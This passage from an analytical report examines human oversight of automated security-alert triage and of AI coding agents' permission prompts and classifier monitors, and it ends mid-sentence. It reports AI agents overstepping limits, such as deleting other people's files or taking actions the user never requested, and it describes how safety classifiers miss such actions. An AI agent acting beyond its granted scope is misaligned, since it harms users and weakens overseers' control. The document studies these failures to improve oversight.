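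At the recommendation step, the analyst still sees the case but may approve the software's verdict by reflex. Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Accuracy* (2025) announces a tool that labels each alert benign or malicious and explains why. The accuracy figure is little guide to how many attacks the tool misses. At the Illinois center, so few alerts came from successful attacks that software could have ruled out a successful attack every time and been right for more than 99.99% of alerts.

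Recommendations can also turn into automatic action as people grow used to them. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulated center where analysts at first verified an AI agent's verdicts, then let it act more independently once they trusted it.

### AACT, a model of analysts' past decisions

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that closes alerts at Sophos, a company that monitors other organizations' networks. AACT predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation into an alert, based on how analysts treated similar alerts over the past day, week and month. Alerts count as similar if they are the same type, or if they involve the same user, machine or other entity at the same customer.

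For each new alert, AACT calculates what share of similar alerts analysts investigated and what share they labeled malicious, both for that customer and, for alerts of the same type, across all customers. It also uses how recently the customer had such an alert and how advanced an attack it would indicate. A model made of many decision trees turns these figures into a probability, and AACT closes the alert if the probability is below a chosen threshold.

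The study's data covered 1,202,868 alerts over six months, of which analysts investigated 161,886, or 13%. Sophos had already removed duplicates and filtered the alerts with rules, so the remaining alerts were harder to dismiss than the raw alerts at Illinois. In six months of live use, AACT closed 61% of about 3.1 million alerts, with a missed-alert rate of 1.36%.

The 1.36% is AACT's wrong closures as a share of all alerts that deserved investigation, not of all alerts it closed. If about 13% of the live alerts deserved investigation, AACT wrongly closed roughly 5,700, or one in every 330 alerts it closed. Turcotte and colleagues put this at less than one a week per customer. They report that in all but two cases the same incident also set off an alert that AACT passed to an analyst, though they could count only the incidents that came to light.

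### Learning from overloaded analysts

A model trained on analysts' closures can learn to repeat their mistakes, just as a filter for drug warnings can learn to repeat prescribers' mistakes. Suppose busy analysts close all 50 alerts of one type in a month without investigating, including two for real attacks. The investigation rate for that type is now zero, so AACT will be more likely to close the next such alert before anyone sees it.

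AACT missed two incidents entirely, both because analysts had mislabeled alerts. AACT updates its counts of analysts' decisions within five minutes, so a wrong label can start to affect other alerts long before anyone corrects it.

Sophos has some protection against this. Turcotte and colleagues say that customers report most mislabeled alerts, so the labels are usually correct by the time Sophos retrains the model. Sophos doesn't train the model on alerts the model itself closed, so the model doesn't learn from its own earlier predictions. Sophos also sends analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts' labels and to decisions that several analysts agree on.

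These measures can't detect an error that both the analysts and the customer miss. The 1.36% comes from the sampled alerts, and analysts decide which of those deserved investigation. If an analyst dismisses a real attack in the sample, the alert counts as correctly closed. The true rate could therefore be higher, especially for attacks that analysts often mistake for normal activity.

Turcotte and colleagues argue that analysts mislabel more alerts as their queue grows, so a shorter queue could improve the labels too. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

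### How language-model agents investigate an alert

AACT relies on how people judged similar alerts, so it has little evidence to use when an attack is new. An agent built on a language model can instead search the logs for evidence about each alert. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay et al., 2025) divides this work among several agents. One classifies each alert and sends it to one or more of seven procedures, such as those for unusual logins or new user accounts. Other agents then look up user records and logs. For an "impossible travel" alert, they check whether the logins were more than 500 miles apart and too close together in time. A final agent compares the evidence and writes a report. CORTEX escalates the alert if any procedure finds cause for concern.

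CORTEX had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools, but took about 152 seconds per alert instead of 45. The results don't include the share of real threats it escalated, so it is hard to say how safe its closures are. CORTEX also classes alerts with insufficient evidence as "non-actionable", together with false alarms. If a center closed everything in that class, it could end an investigation just because a search for evidence had failed.

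Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) show in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that this is a real danger. They built ALERT-BENCH, a test that replays four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network under attack. The agent gets one alert, decides what to search for in the surrounding records, and then dismisses or escalates the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack.

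Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organizing an agent's work, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. All five missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The table shows three of the five, along with AIDA, a system that Tsegai and colleagues designed afterward. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes.

| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts missed | Tokens per alert |
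|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and decides | 40.4% | 5,075 |
| Self-Consistency | Takes the majority verdict of three investigations | 54.2% | 28,002 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Answers its own checking questions, then revises its verdict | 70.2% | 33,438 |
| AIDA | Uses separate agents to investigate, challenge and judge | 3.1% | 33,942 |

The agents' records showed three problems.

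- **Empty searches:** Agents often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that nothing had happened. One approach dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, but 30.3% when at least one search found something. An agent may find nothing simply because it searched for the wrong thing.
- **Self-review:** Agents that reviewed their own work made it worse. One approach corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and spoiled 132.
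- **Too little checking before dismissal:** Agents made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating it. In four of the five approaches, those searches found fewer records before a dismissal, although a wrong dismissal is the error that nobody else is likely to catch.

In AIDA, one agent gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. A second agent challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third makes the final decision. AIDA closes an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, and 18.0% of alerts came from the attack, so it added very little unnecessary work.

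Much of the improvement seems to come from how the first agent gathers evidence. It has to treat a search that finds nothing as inconclusive. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, this agent alone caught 92.6% of attacks, the same share as the full system, while using less than a fifth of the tokens. The other agents mainly reduced false alarms. In the main test, the final agent overturned 31 verdicts, all of which would have escalated a benign alert.

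Current models are much stronger than GPT-4.1, so an agent built today might miss far fewer attacks even with a simple design. But AIDA used GPT-4.1 too, which shows that a center can make large gains by changing how an agent investigates.

The test also provides little evidence about attacks other than scanning a website for pages or weaknesses, which produced all but five of the 225 attack alerts. AIDA missed all three alerts from a different kind of scanning and one of the two for privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains more control over a machine. These numbers are too small to support a conclusion, but privilege escalation is much more serious than a scan. Analysts at a working center may not want to see most scans at all, since failed attempts alone can set off more alerts than they could review, as happened at Illinois.

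### When an organization's criteria change

Whether an alert deserves an analyst's time depends on the organization and changes over time, so even a perfect investigation of the alert isn't enough to decide. For example, an alert about contact with a known attacker's internet address may be urgent until the firewall blocks that address, after which the same alert may need no response.

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) deals with this by rewriting the agent's instructions as analysts' decisions change. The software writes a guide from 100 recent alerts and the analysts' verdicts on them, then revises it wherever the agent got an alert wrong. It accepts a guide only if the agent, using it, escalates every alert in the set that analysts escalated. If no guide passes, all the alerts go to people, which adds to their work but avoids hiding threats.

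Chen and colleagues tested REFINE on four kinds of alert from a large company, using 150 later alerts of each kind. It missed no threats in three of the groups, although one of those groups contained only five threats. In the fourth, which covered suspicious programs running on computers, it missed about 19% of the threats, or roughly 12 of 60. Passing the test on past alerts therefore did not guarantee that REFINE would catch the threats among later ones.

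The company's benign activity changed too. For alerts about possible credential theft, REFINE was right on 91% of the earlier alerts but only 54% of the later ones. About 88% of the later benign alerts came from programs that hadn't appeared in the earlier set. The agent escalated many of these, which gave analysts more work but caused no missed threats.

Once REFINE is in use, people check a sample of the alerts it has closed. A single missed threat or a clear drop in accuracy triggers a new guide based on the latest decisions. This keeps the software up to date only if those decisions are good. Chen and colleagues treat inconsistent verdicts as differences in standards, not as errors. If analysts stop escalating a type of alert, the company may have changed its policy or the analysts may be too busy. The verdicts look the same in both cases, so someone who knows the reason should approve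 the new guide.

### How analysts use language models

Researchers studying analysts' own use of language models have mostly treated the models as an aid to understanding alerts. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts mostly asked for explanations of commands and other technical data or for help with their writing, and seldom asked for a verdict on a case.

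This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that analysts would refuse to delegate decisions. The model had no access to eSentire's internal systems, so it couldn't investigate or close an alert. It was also far weaker than current models. Analysts may rely more on a tool that searches the logs itself and is nearly always right.

More recent interviews suggest that this worries practitioners. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them at 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most wanted assistance rather than automation, and nearly all rated over-reliance as the greatest of five risks. A few admitted they didn't always check a model's output. One manager expected people to skip a review because the tool had been working well, then skip it again, until the model was making more and more of the decisions without anyone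 noticing. That would be de facto delegation, because nobody would have chosen to automate them.

Some interviewees were more willing to automate. One analyst argued that acting too late is riskier than acting wrongly, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That is a good argument for automatic blocking, where the affected user will complain about a mistake. It doesn't apply to automatic closure, where analysts don't see the alert and so won't complain if the software closed it by mistake.

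According to Elastic's download page for the *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), 79% of security centers use AI tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. If both figures are shares of all centers, 43% use AI without a defined workflow. Those centers can't easily tell whether a person reached a verdict independently or copied it from a model.

There is little public evidence on live systems. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies, of which only a small share came from production or field use. Sophos's 61% is one of the few published closure rates from a working center. The security chief of one large international company told Thurner and colleagues that the company already used a language model to triage impossible-travel alerts, but the study gives no closure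 or error rate.

### Automatic closure compared with an unread queue

The case for automatic closure is strongest when analysts don't have time to review every alert. Suppose a center gets 1,000 alerts a day, 20 of them real threats, and has time to review 400. If analysts choose alerts at random, they will see about eight of the threats. Software with AACT's published rates would close 610 alerts, and analysts could review the remaining 390, which would contain nearly all 20 threats. The software would do worse than random selection only if it closed more than 60% of the real threats.

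A good ranking would narrow this gap, because analysts would reach more than eight threats even if software closed no alerts. But closing benign alerts may also help analysts judge the rest, since people find targets more reliably when targets are less rare. In the Sophos data, analysts had investigated 13% of all alerts, but 34% of those that AACT hadn't closed.

The main argument against automatic closure is that software repeats its errors. Suppose an attacker sets off five alerts of the same type over several weeks. If analysts read a random 40% of the queue, they have a 92% chance of reading at least one of the five. Software that has learned to close that type will close all five. A closed alert usually gets no second look, so the center may never discover the mistake. The sepsis alerts that a language model removes before a nurse sees them carry the same risk.

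Automatic closure is therefore easier to defend than an unread queue only if the center regularly checks what its software closes. Otherwise, the center has a shorter queue but doesn't know how many threats the software has closed.

### Sampling closed alerts

A center can look for wrongly closed alerts by having analysts investigate a random sample of all closed alerts as if the software had never judged them. The sample has to be fairly large because real threats among closed alerts should be rare.

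Suppose the software closes 10,000 alerts in a week, including 20 real threats. Analysts investigate 200 of them, which takes about 33 hours at ten minutes each, or most of one person's working week. They have about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one of the 20 threats. If they find none, the center can't conclude that the software is safe, because a clean sample of 200 is consistent with up to about 150 threats among the 10,000. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20, analysts would need to investigate about 1,400 alerts, which they could spread over seven weeks if the software and the threats stay much the same.

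Sampling by type of alert can find many more threats for the same effort. Sophos takes equal numbers from each category so the most common alerts don't fill the sample. Suppose the 10,000 closed alerts fall into 20 categories, and all 20 threats are in a rare category with only 100 alerts. That category would make up about 1% of a simple random sample, but 5% of a sample split equally among the categories.

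| | 200 alerts at random | 10 alerts from each category |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts sampled from the rare category | about 2 | 10 |
| Threats the sample should contain | 0.4 | 2 |
| Chance of finding at least one threat | 33% | about 90% |

The center then has to correct for the uneven sampling. Both threats found in the 200 sampled alerts came from a category with only 100 closed alerts, so the right estimate is 20% of 100, or 20 threats a week. Applying the sample's overall error rate of 1% to all closed alerts would give 100 threats a week. The result also shows which category has the problem, so the center can send that category back to analysts and leave the rest of the automation running.

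If analysts miss half of the threats in a sample of alerts the software closed, the center will underestimate the software's errors by half. They will probably miss more if they know the software judged the alerts benign, or if they have to fit the reviews into a full queue. The center should hide the software's verdict from them and set aside time for the reviews, ideally with a second analyst on difficult cases. It can measure how often reviewers miss threats by planting test cases with known answers.

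## Permission prompts in AI coding tools

AI coding agents write and run code on a programmer's computer, and many of them ask permission before doing anything risky. If nobody answers the prompt, the work stops, whereas suspicious activity continues when nobody opens a security alert. The programmer wants the task finished and can resume it with one click, so a flood of prompts leads to hasty approvals instead of a backlog.

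### How an agent asks for permission

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has the most public data on permission prompts. In Manual mode, it can read files in the project folder freely but stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user sees the command and approves or rejects it. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes another option, "Yes, and don't ask again". Users can also write allow rules, which let matching commands run without a prompt, or turn off nearly all prompts.

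An agent fixing a bug might ask permission to run the tests, install a package, run the tests again and delete some temporary files. Each request holds up everything after it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and one complained that constant clicking cancels out the time the agent is supposed to save.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

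Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful programmer would approve most of them. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that programmers are careless, just as a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are.

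Many users have stopped answering prompts for whole classes of command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some commands in advance. About 5% had allowed every command, and another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. If these are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule allowed nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. For these users, a command now runs unless someone stops it.

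Claude Code can also present a plan for a task and wait for approval before starting. Users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for individual commands.

One likely reason is that a programmer might see a few plans a day, but dozens or hundreds of prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget, and contrasts a system that asks five times a day with one that asks five hundred times. The second will probably get worse answers to its important questions, even if it asks every important question the first one does.

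Plans are also easier to judge than commands, because a plan describes what the agent intends to do and the programmer can compare that with what they wanted. A command may reveal very little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. Even someone who reads the prompt carefully has to open the file to tell whether the command is safe.

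But the contrast doesn't show that people review commands badly. Rejecting a plan is often a way of asking for changes, and plans may need changes far more often than commands do. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands were wrong, perfect reviewers would produce these figures. The contrast does show that users don't approve everything the agent puts in front of them, so asking them to make fewer, larger decisions looks promising. Some commands would still need checking, because a sensible plan to delete old branches of a project can lead to a command that deletes a colleague's work.

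Programmers' own accounts suggest that they give many prompts little attention. In Salerno and colleagues' follow-up survey of 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that, of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review can miss the resulting harm, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

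### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people catch bad commands. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

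The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, a separate AI model that judges whether an action should go ahead, blocked 937 of them (89%).

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check on the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

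The experiment also comes very close to testing delegation directly, because the agent's request changed from an ordinary command to a dangerous one and 86% of testers still approved it. For those testers, the agent effectively decided what to run, and the prompt was only nominally a review.

### Fatigue and other explanations

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like alert fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses. If testers had kept up their early rejection rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143 and still missed 83%.

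The decline may have another cause. Anthropic doesn't report randomizing session length or the position of the dangerous command. Testers who click through without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than those who check each command, so careless testers could be overrepresented among those who saw the dangerous command late. The catch rate would then fall even if no individual tester got worse.

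The poor early results probably have several causes. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a mistake wouldn't have harmed them, and approving everything in a test environment may have seemed reasonable. Dangerous commands were also rare, and people in laboratory studies miss rare targets even when looking for them is their only task. A programmer whose own database was at risk might do better than 13.6%, though nobody knows by how much.

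Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results don't show whether about one tester in seven was reliably careful or every tester was careful about one time in seven. Giving risky work to a company's careful reviewers could help only in the first case, because in the second no reviewer would be reliably careful.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who rejected every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't say how many ordinary commands the classifier would have blocked in these sessions. In an earlier test described in its March article, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Such cases are harder to recognize than a plainly dangerous command and closer to what goes wrong in daily use.

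Anthropic sells Claude Code, and nobody seems to have published a replication. The nearest independent comparison is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as posting publicly that the user was traveling, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task.

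Yan's result is far better than 13.6%. The prompts in that study described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third concerned an action that went too far. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these helped most, but they suggest that 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human attention.

### The classifier becomes the default reviewer

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which the classifier reviews actions instead of the user, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Its current documentation lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in general. An action now goes through these steps:

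1. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project without review. Anthropic reasons that users can inspect the edits later through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
2. The classifier looks at nearly everything else, including commands and network requests. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.
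3. A quick first pass errs toward blocking. If it flags the action, the classifier reasons about it at more length before deciding.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual prompts.

A person must still approve a few actions, such as those for which the user has written a rule requiring a prompt. The classifier openly decides on the rest, and the actions it approves run without anyone clicking.

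The makers of the code editor Cursor have made a similar change. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

### Whether the classifier is the better reviewer

The case for auto mode is strongest for people who weren't reviewing anything. Auto mode sets aside allow rules broad enough to let any code run, so for many users the classifier now checks commands that nobody checked before. Wrongly blocking a command also does little harm, because the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

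Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so manual sessions may have been riskier from the start. Some users switch to manual review when more is at stake. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but approves each action when the work touches other teams.

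At the experiment's rates, people would let through 86 of every 100 dangerous commands and the classifier would let through 11. Agents left alone for longer may attempt more dangerous commands, but they would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before the classifier let through as many as people did. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at business customers submit only about 25% more code changes.

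The developer Willison (2026) replied to Anthropic the day after its announcement. He agreed that a classifier is better than constant approval requests, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He prefers to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that less depends on human or automated judgment.

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who actually checks every command. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

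The most serious objection is that a classifier can't account for limits the user never stated. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Independent tests have found the same weakness on deliberately ambiguous tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an early version of auto mode let through 81% of unsafe actions. More than a third of all actions that changed something were file edits, which the classifier didn't check. An agent could, for example, cancel someone else's job by editing the file that listed the jobs.

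*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer classifiers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on the same tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for certain tickets without saying whose. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the classifier approved the deletion. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the classifiers judge the same actions again.

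| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds actions blocked, original request | 46% | 7% | 20% |
| Permitted actions blocked, original request | 37% | 10% | 31% |
| Out-of-bounds actions blocked, limits stated | 92% | 74–80% | 80% |
| Permitted actions blocked, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

With the original requests, none of the classifiers blocked out-of-bounds actions significantly more often than permitted ones, so their review was nominal too. They did much better when they were given the limits. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, the agents proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 runs.

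The limits were deliberately left out of these tests, so the original miss rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. The added sentences came from the answer key, and a real user would probably forget some of the limits. Still, the results suggest that a programmer's attention is more useful at the start of a task, when one sentence can settle many later decisions, than at the fiftieth prompt.

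Getting people to set limits in advance may be hard. Another group in Yan's study wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions through prompts. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, and blocked only about 40% of all overreaching actions.

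Showing people only the suspicious cases may not be enough either. In a third group, a model let eight of the necessary actions through and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants in this group blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the people who had to approve all 18 actions. The participants were amateurs with nothing at stake, and some may have wanted the $12 travel insurance policy that they hadn't asked for. But a company that relies on people to review the actions its classifier flags should measure how often they block the ones that go too far.

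## How to test whether human review still affects decisions

An organization that relies on people to review alerts usually knows how often reviewers approve, override or dismiss them. These rates are easy to collect, but they don't show whether reviewers can tell true alerts from false ones, or whether outcomes would be different without human review.

### Why override and approval rates mislead

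Suppose two reviewers get the same 100 alerts, ten of which are true. Each acts on ten alerts and dismisses 90.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts acted on | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| False alerts acted on | 1 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Share of alerts dismissed | 90% | 90% |
| Share of dismissals that were right | 99% | 90% |

These reviewers resemble the careful and random prescribers described earlier. Neither their dismissal rates nor the share of their dismissals that were correct shows how much better Reviewer A is.

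Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI in software security, points out that a person who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing its output. But an override rate that matches the machine's error rate doesn't show that the review is effective, because the person may be overriding the wrong cases.

### Comparing responses to true and false alerts

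A better test compares how likely a reviewer is to act on a true alert with how likely they are to act on a false one. Let *p* be the PPV, *h* the chance of action on a true alert, and *f* the chance of action on a false one. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an alert is true, given that the reviewer acted on it, are

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{action})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{action})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{h}{f}$$

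The first factor depends on the alerts and the second on the reviewer. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9. Reviewer A acts on 90% of true alerts and about 1.1% of false ones, so *h*/*f* is 81 and the odds rise to 9 to 1. Reviewer B acts on 10% of both, so the odds stay at 1 to 9. B's review adds nothing, since choosing ten alerts at random would do just as well on average. Review also adds nothing whenever *h* and *f* are equal, including when a reviewer acts on every alert or on none.

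Both chances rise when a reviewer becomes more willing to act, so neither measures ability alone. Signal detection theory separates ability from willingness with a quantity called *d′*:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Reviewer A has a *d′* of about 3.6 and Reviewer B has a *d′* of 0. A reviewer who acts on 84% of true alerts and 16% of false ones has a *d′* of 2, and so does one who acts less often, on 50% of true alerts and 2.3% of false ones. These two reviewers are equally good at telling true alerts from false ones, and which is the better choice depends on how harmful a miss is. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

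This test is imprecise when it includes few alerts. Reviewer B acted on one true alert out of ten, which is consistent with a real rate from under 1% to about 45%, so B could be a fairly good reviewer who did unusually badly on this test. A perfect score is also a problem because it makes *d′* infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends combining results from several tests and adding half a case to each count, which turns ten out of ten into about 95%.

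Finding out which alerts were true is often harder. Staff tend to follow up the alerts they acted on and learn little about the others, so someone also has to investigate a random sample of the dismissed alerts. Few organizations do this. The TREWS sepsis study is an exception, because its researchers could check the records of every flagged patient.

### Time spent on each case

Review times can show that alerts were closed too quickly for a proper check. If experienced staff need ten minutes to investigate a type of alert and the typical reviewer closes it in 20 seconds, most of those alerts didn't get a full investigation. Ghanem argues that a person should approve individual actions only if there is enough time for a competent review. If there isn't, the organization should limit what the machine may do on its own and audit a sample afterward.

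Review time is weak evidence of how carefully someone reviewed an alert. A quick decision can be a good one, as with familiar drug warnings, and a reviewer who took a long time may have been on the phone. For a fair baseline, an organization should time skilled reviewers who have no queue waiting, separately for each type of alert.

### Planted cases

An organization that can't wait for rare true cases can plant some, as airport baggage screening does with fictitious weapons. Because the organization knows the right answers, it can calculate *h* directly. It should plant harmless cases too, or a reviewer who flags everything will get a perfect score.

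A test needs many planted cases. If a reviewer catches 18 out of 20, their real catch rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so testing a whole team usually makes more sense than ranking its members. The cases also have to be safe. A planted drug order must never reach a patient, and a planted break-in takes an analyst away from real alerts.

The results can be too optimistic. Reviewers may learn to recognize planted cases, so Ghanem recommends keeping them confidential and changing them regularly. Planting also makes true cases more common and therefore easier to find, so the catch rate may fall when planting stops.

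Reviewers may also miss the same cases that the software gets wrong, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose the software gets 10% of its outputs wrong, and reviewers miss 20% of planted errors. If reviewers missed the software's own errors at the same rate, 2% of outputs would be wrong and still get through. If they miss 60% of the software's own errors, that share rises to 6%, three times what the planted errors suggested. Ghanem calls this multiple the "coincident-failure ratio". To measure it, an organization needs a sample of the software's real errors as well as planted ones.

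Planted cases could also show how volume affects review if the organization inserts them at both busy and quiet times. Ghanem predicts that at high volume, auditing a sample of automated actions will catch more errors than having a person approve each one. This is still a hypothesis, and it would be wrong if people kept catching the same share of errors as the number of approvals rose.

### A judgment recorded before the score

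Reviewers can also record their own judgment before they see the software's score or recommendation. The organization can then count how often they changed their minds and check whether they were right to. If their final decisions always match the software's output, even when their first judgments didn't, the software is effectively making the decisions.

Requiring reviewers to enter their own judgment before they see the score can improve review as well as measure it. Ghanem cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on a machine when they had to form a judgment before seeing its answer. But this step takes extra time, and a hurried reviewer may enter anything to get to the score.

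It is also hard to use in an alert queue, because reviewers who see only flagged cases know that each one scored high. Mixing in some unflagged cases, without telling reviewers which were flagged, fixes this.

### Samples from below the threshold

Unflagged cases are worth sampling too, because reviewers can't correct decisions they never see. In the earlier hospital example, the software flagged 18 of 30 ill patients. A nurse who acted on 90% of those true alerts would reach only about 16 of the 30, or 54%. A test that covered only the nurse's alerts would give a figure of 90%, because it would leave out the 12 ill patients the software missed.

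To check for ill patients below the threshold, the hospital could have someone examine a random sample of 200 of the 885 unflagged patients. With 12 ill patients among the 885, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. A security center checking the alerts its software closes would need a far larger sample, because threats are much rarer. Sampling below the threshold doesn't measure the reviewers' skill, so it can't replace the other tests.

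### Outcomes with and without the reviewer

The most direct test is to compare results with and without the reviewer. If the right answers later become known, the organization can work out what would have happened if it had followed every recommendation the software made. By this test, the people in the coding-prompt study barely improved on the classifier's results.

A test of human review of alerts depends on what would replace the reviewer. The MetroHealth sepsis trial tested the alert and the staff's response together. To test the staff's judgment alone, the hospital would have to compare it with a fixed rule, such as having a doctor examine every flagged patient.

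Reviewers can make results worse. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) gave 60 students a simulated quality-control job. The students judged from a rectangle's length whether a product was faulty, and an imperfect detector showed a red or green light as a second opinion. Douer and Meyer varied how informative the lengths and the lights were. The table shows the *d′* for each combination.

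| | Length alone | Detector alone | Student using both | Best possible use of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear lengths, weak detector | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Unclear lengths, strong detector | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Clear lengths, weak detector | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Clear lengths, strong detector | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

When the detector was much better than the students, their involvement lowered sensitivity (*d′*) from 2.3 to 2.0, and they would have done better to follow the detector's light every time. They helped most when they had good information of their own. This was a simple laboratory task, but it shows that adding a person to a good detector doesn't always improve the results.

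### How much of the outcome comes from the person

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to an outcome. Their method uses entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory. A yes-or-no outcome has an entropy of one bit if both results are equally likely and zero if the result is always the same.

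Let *Y* be the machine's output and *Z* the action that follows. The human share is

$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the action and *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. A share of 0 means that the output completely determines the action. A share of 1 means that the action doesn't depend on the output at all.

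Suppose a machine recommends approval for half of all cases and rejection for the other half, and a reviewer reverses 3% of each. Half the final decisions are approvals, so *H*(*Z*) is one bit. Anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision 97% of the time, which leaves an uncertainty of

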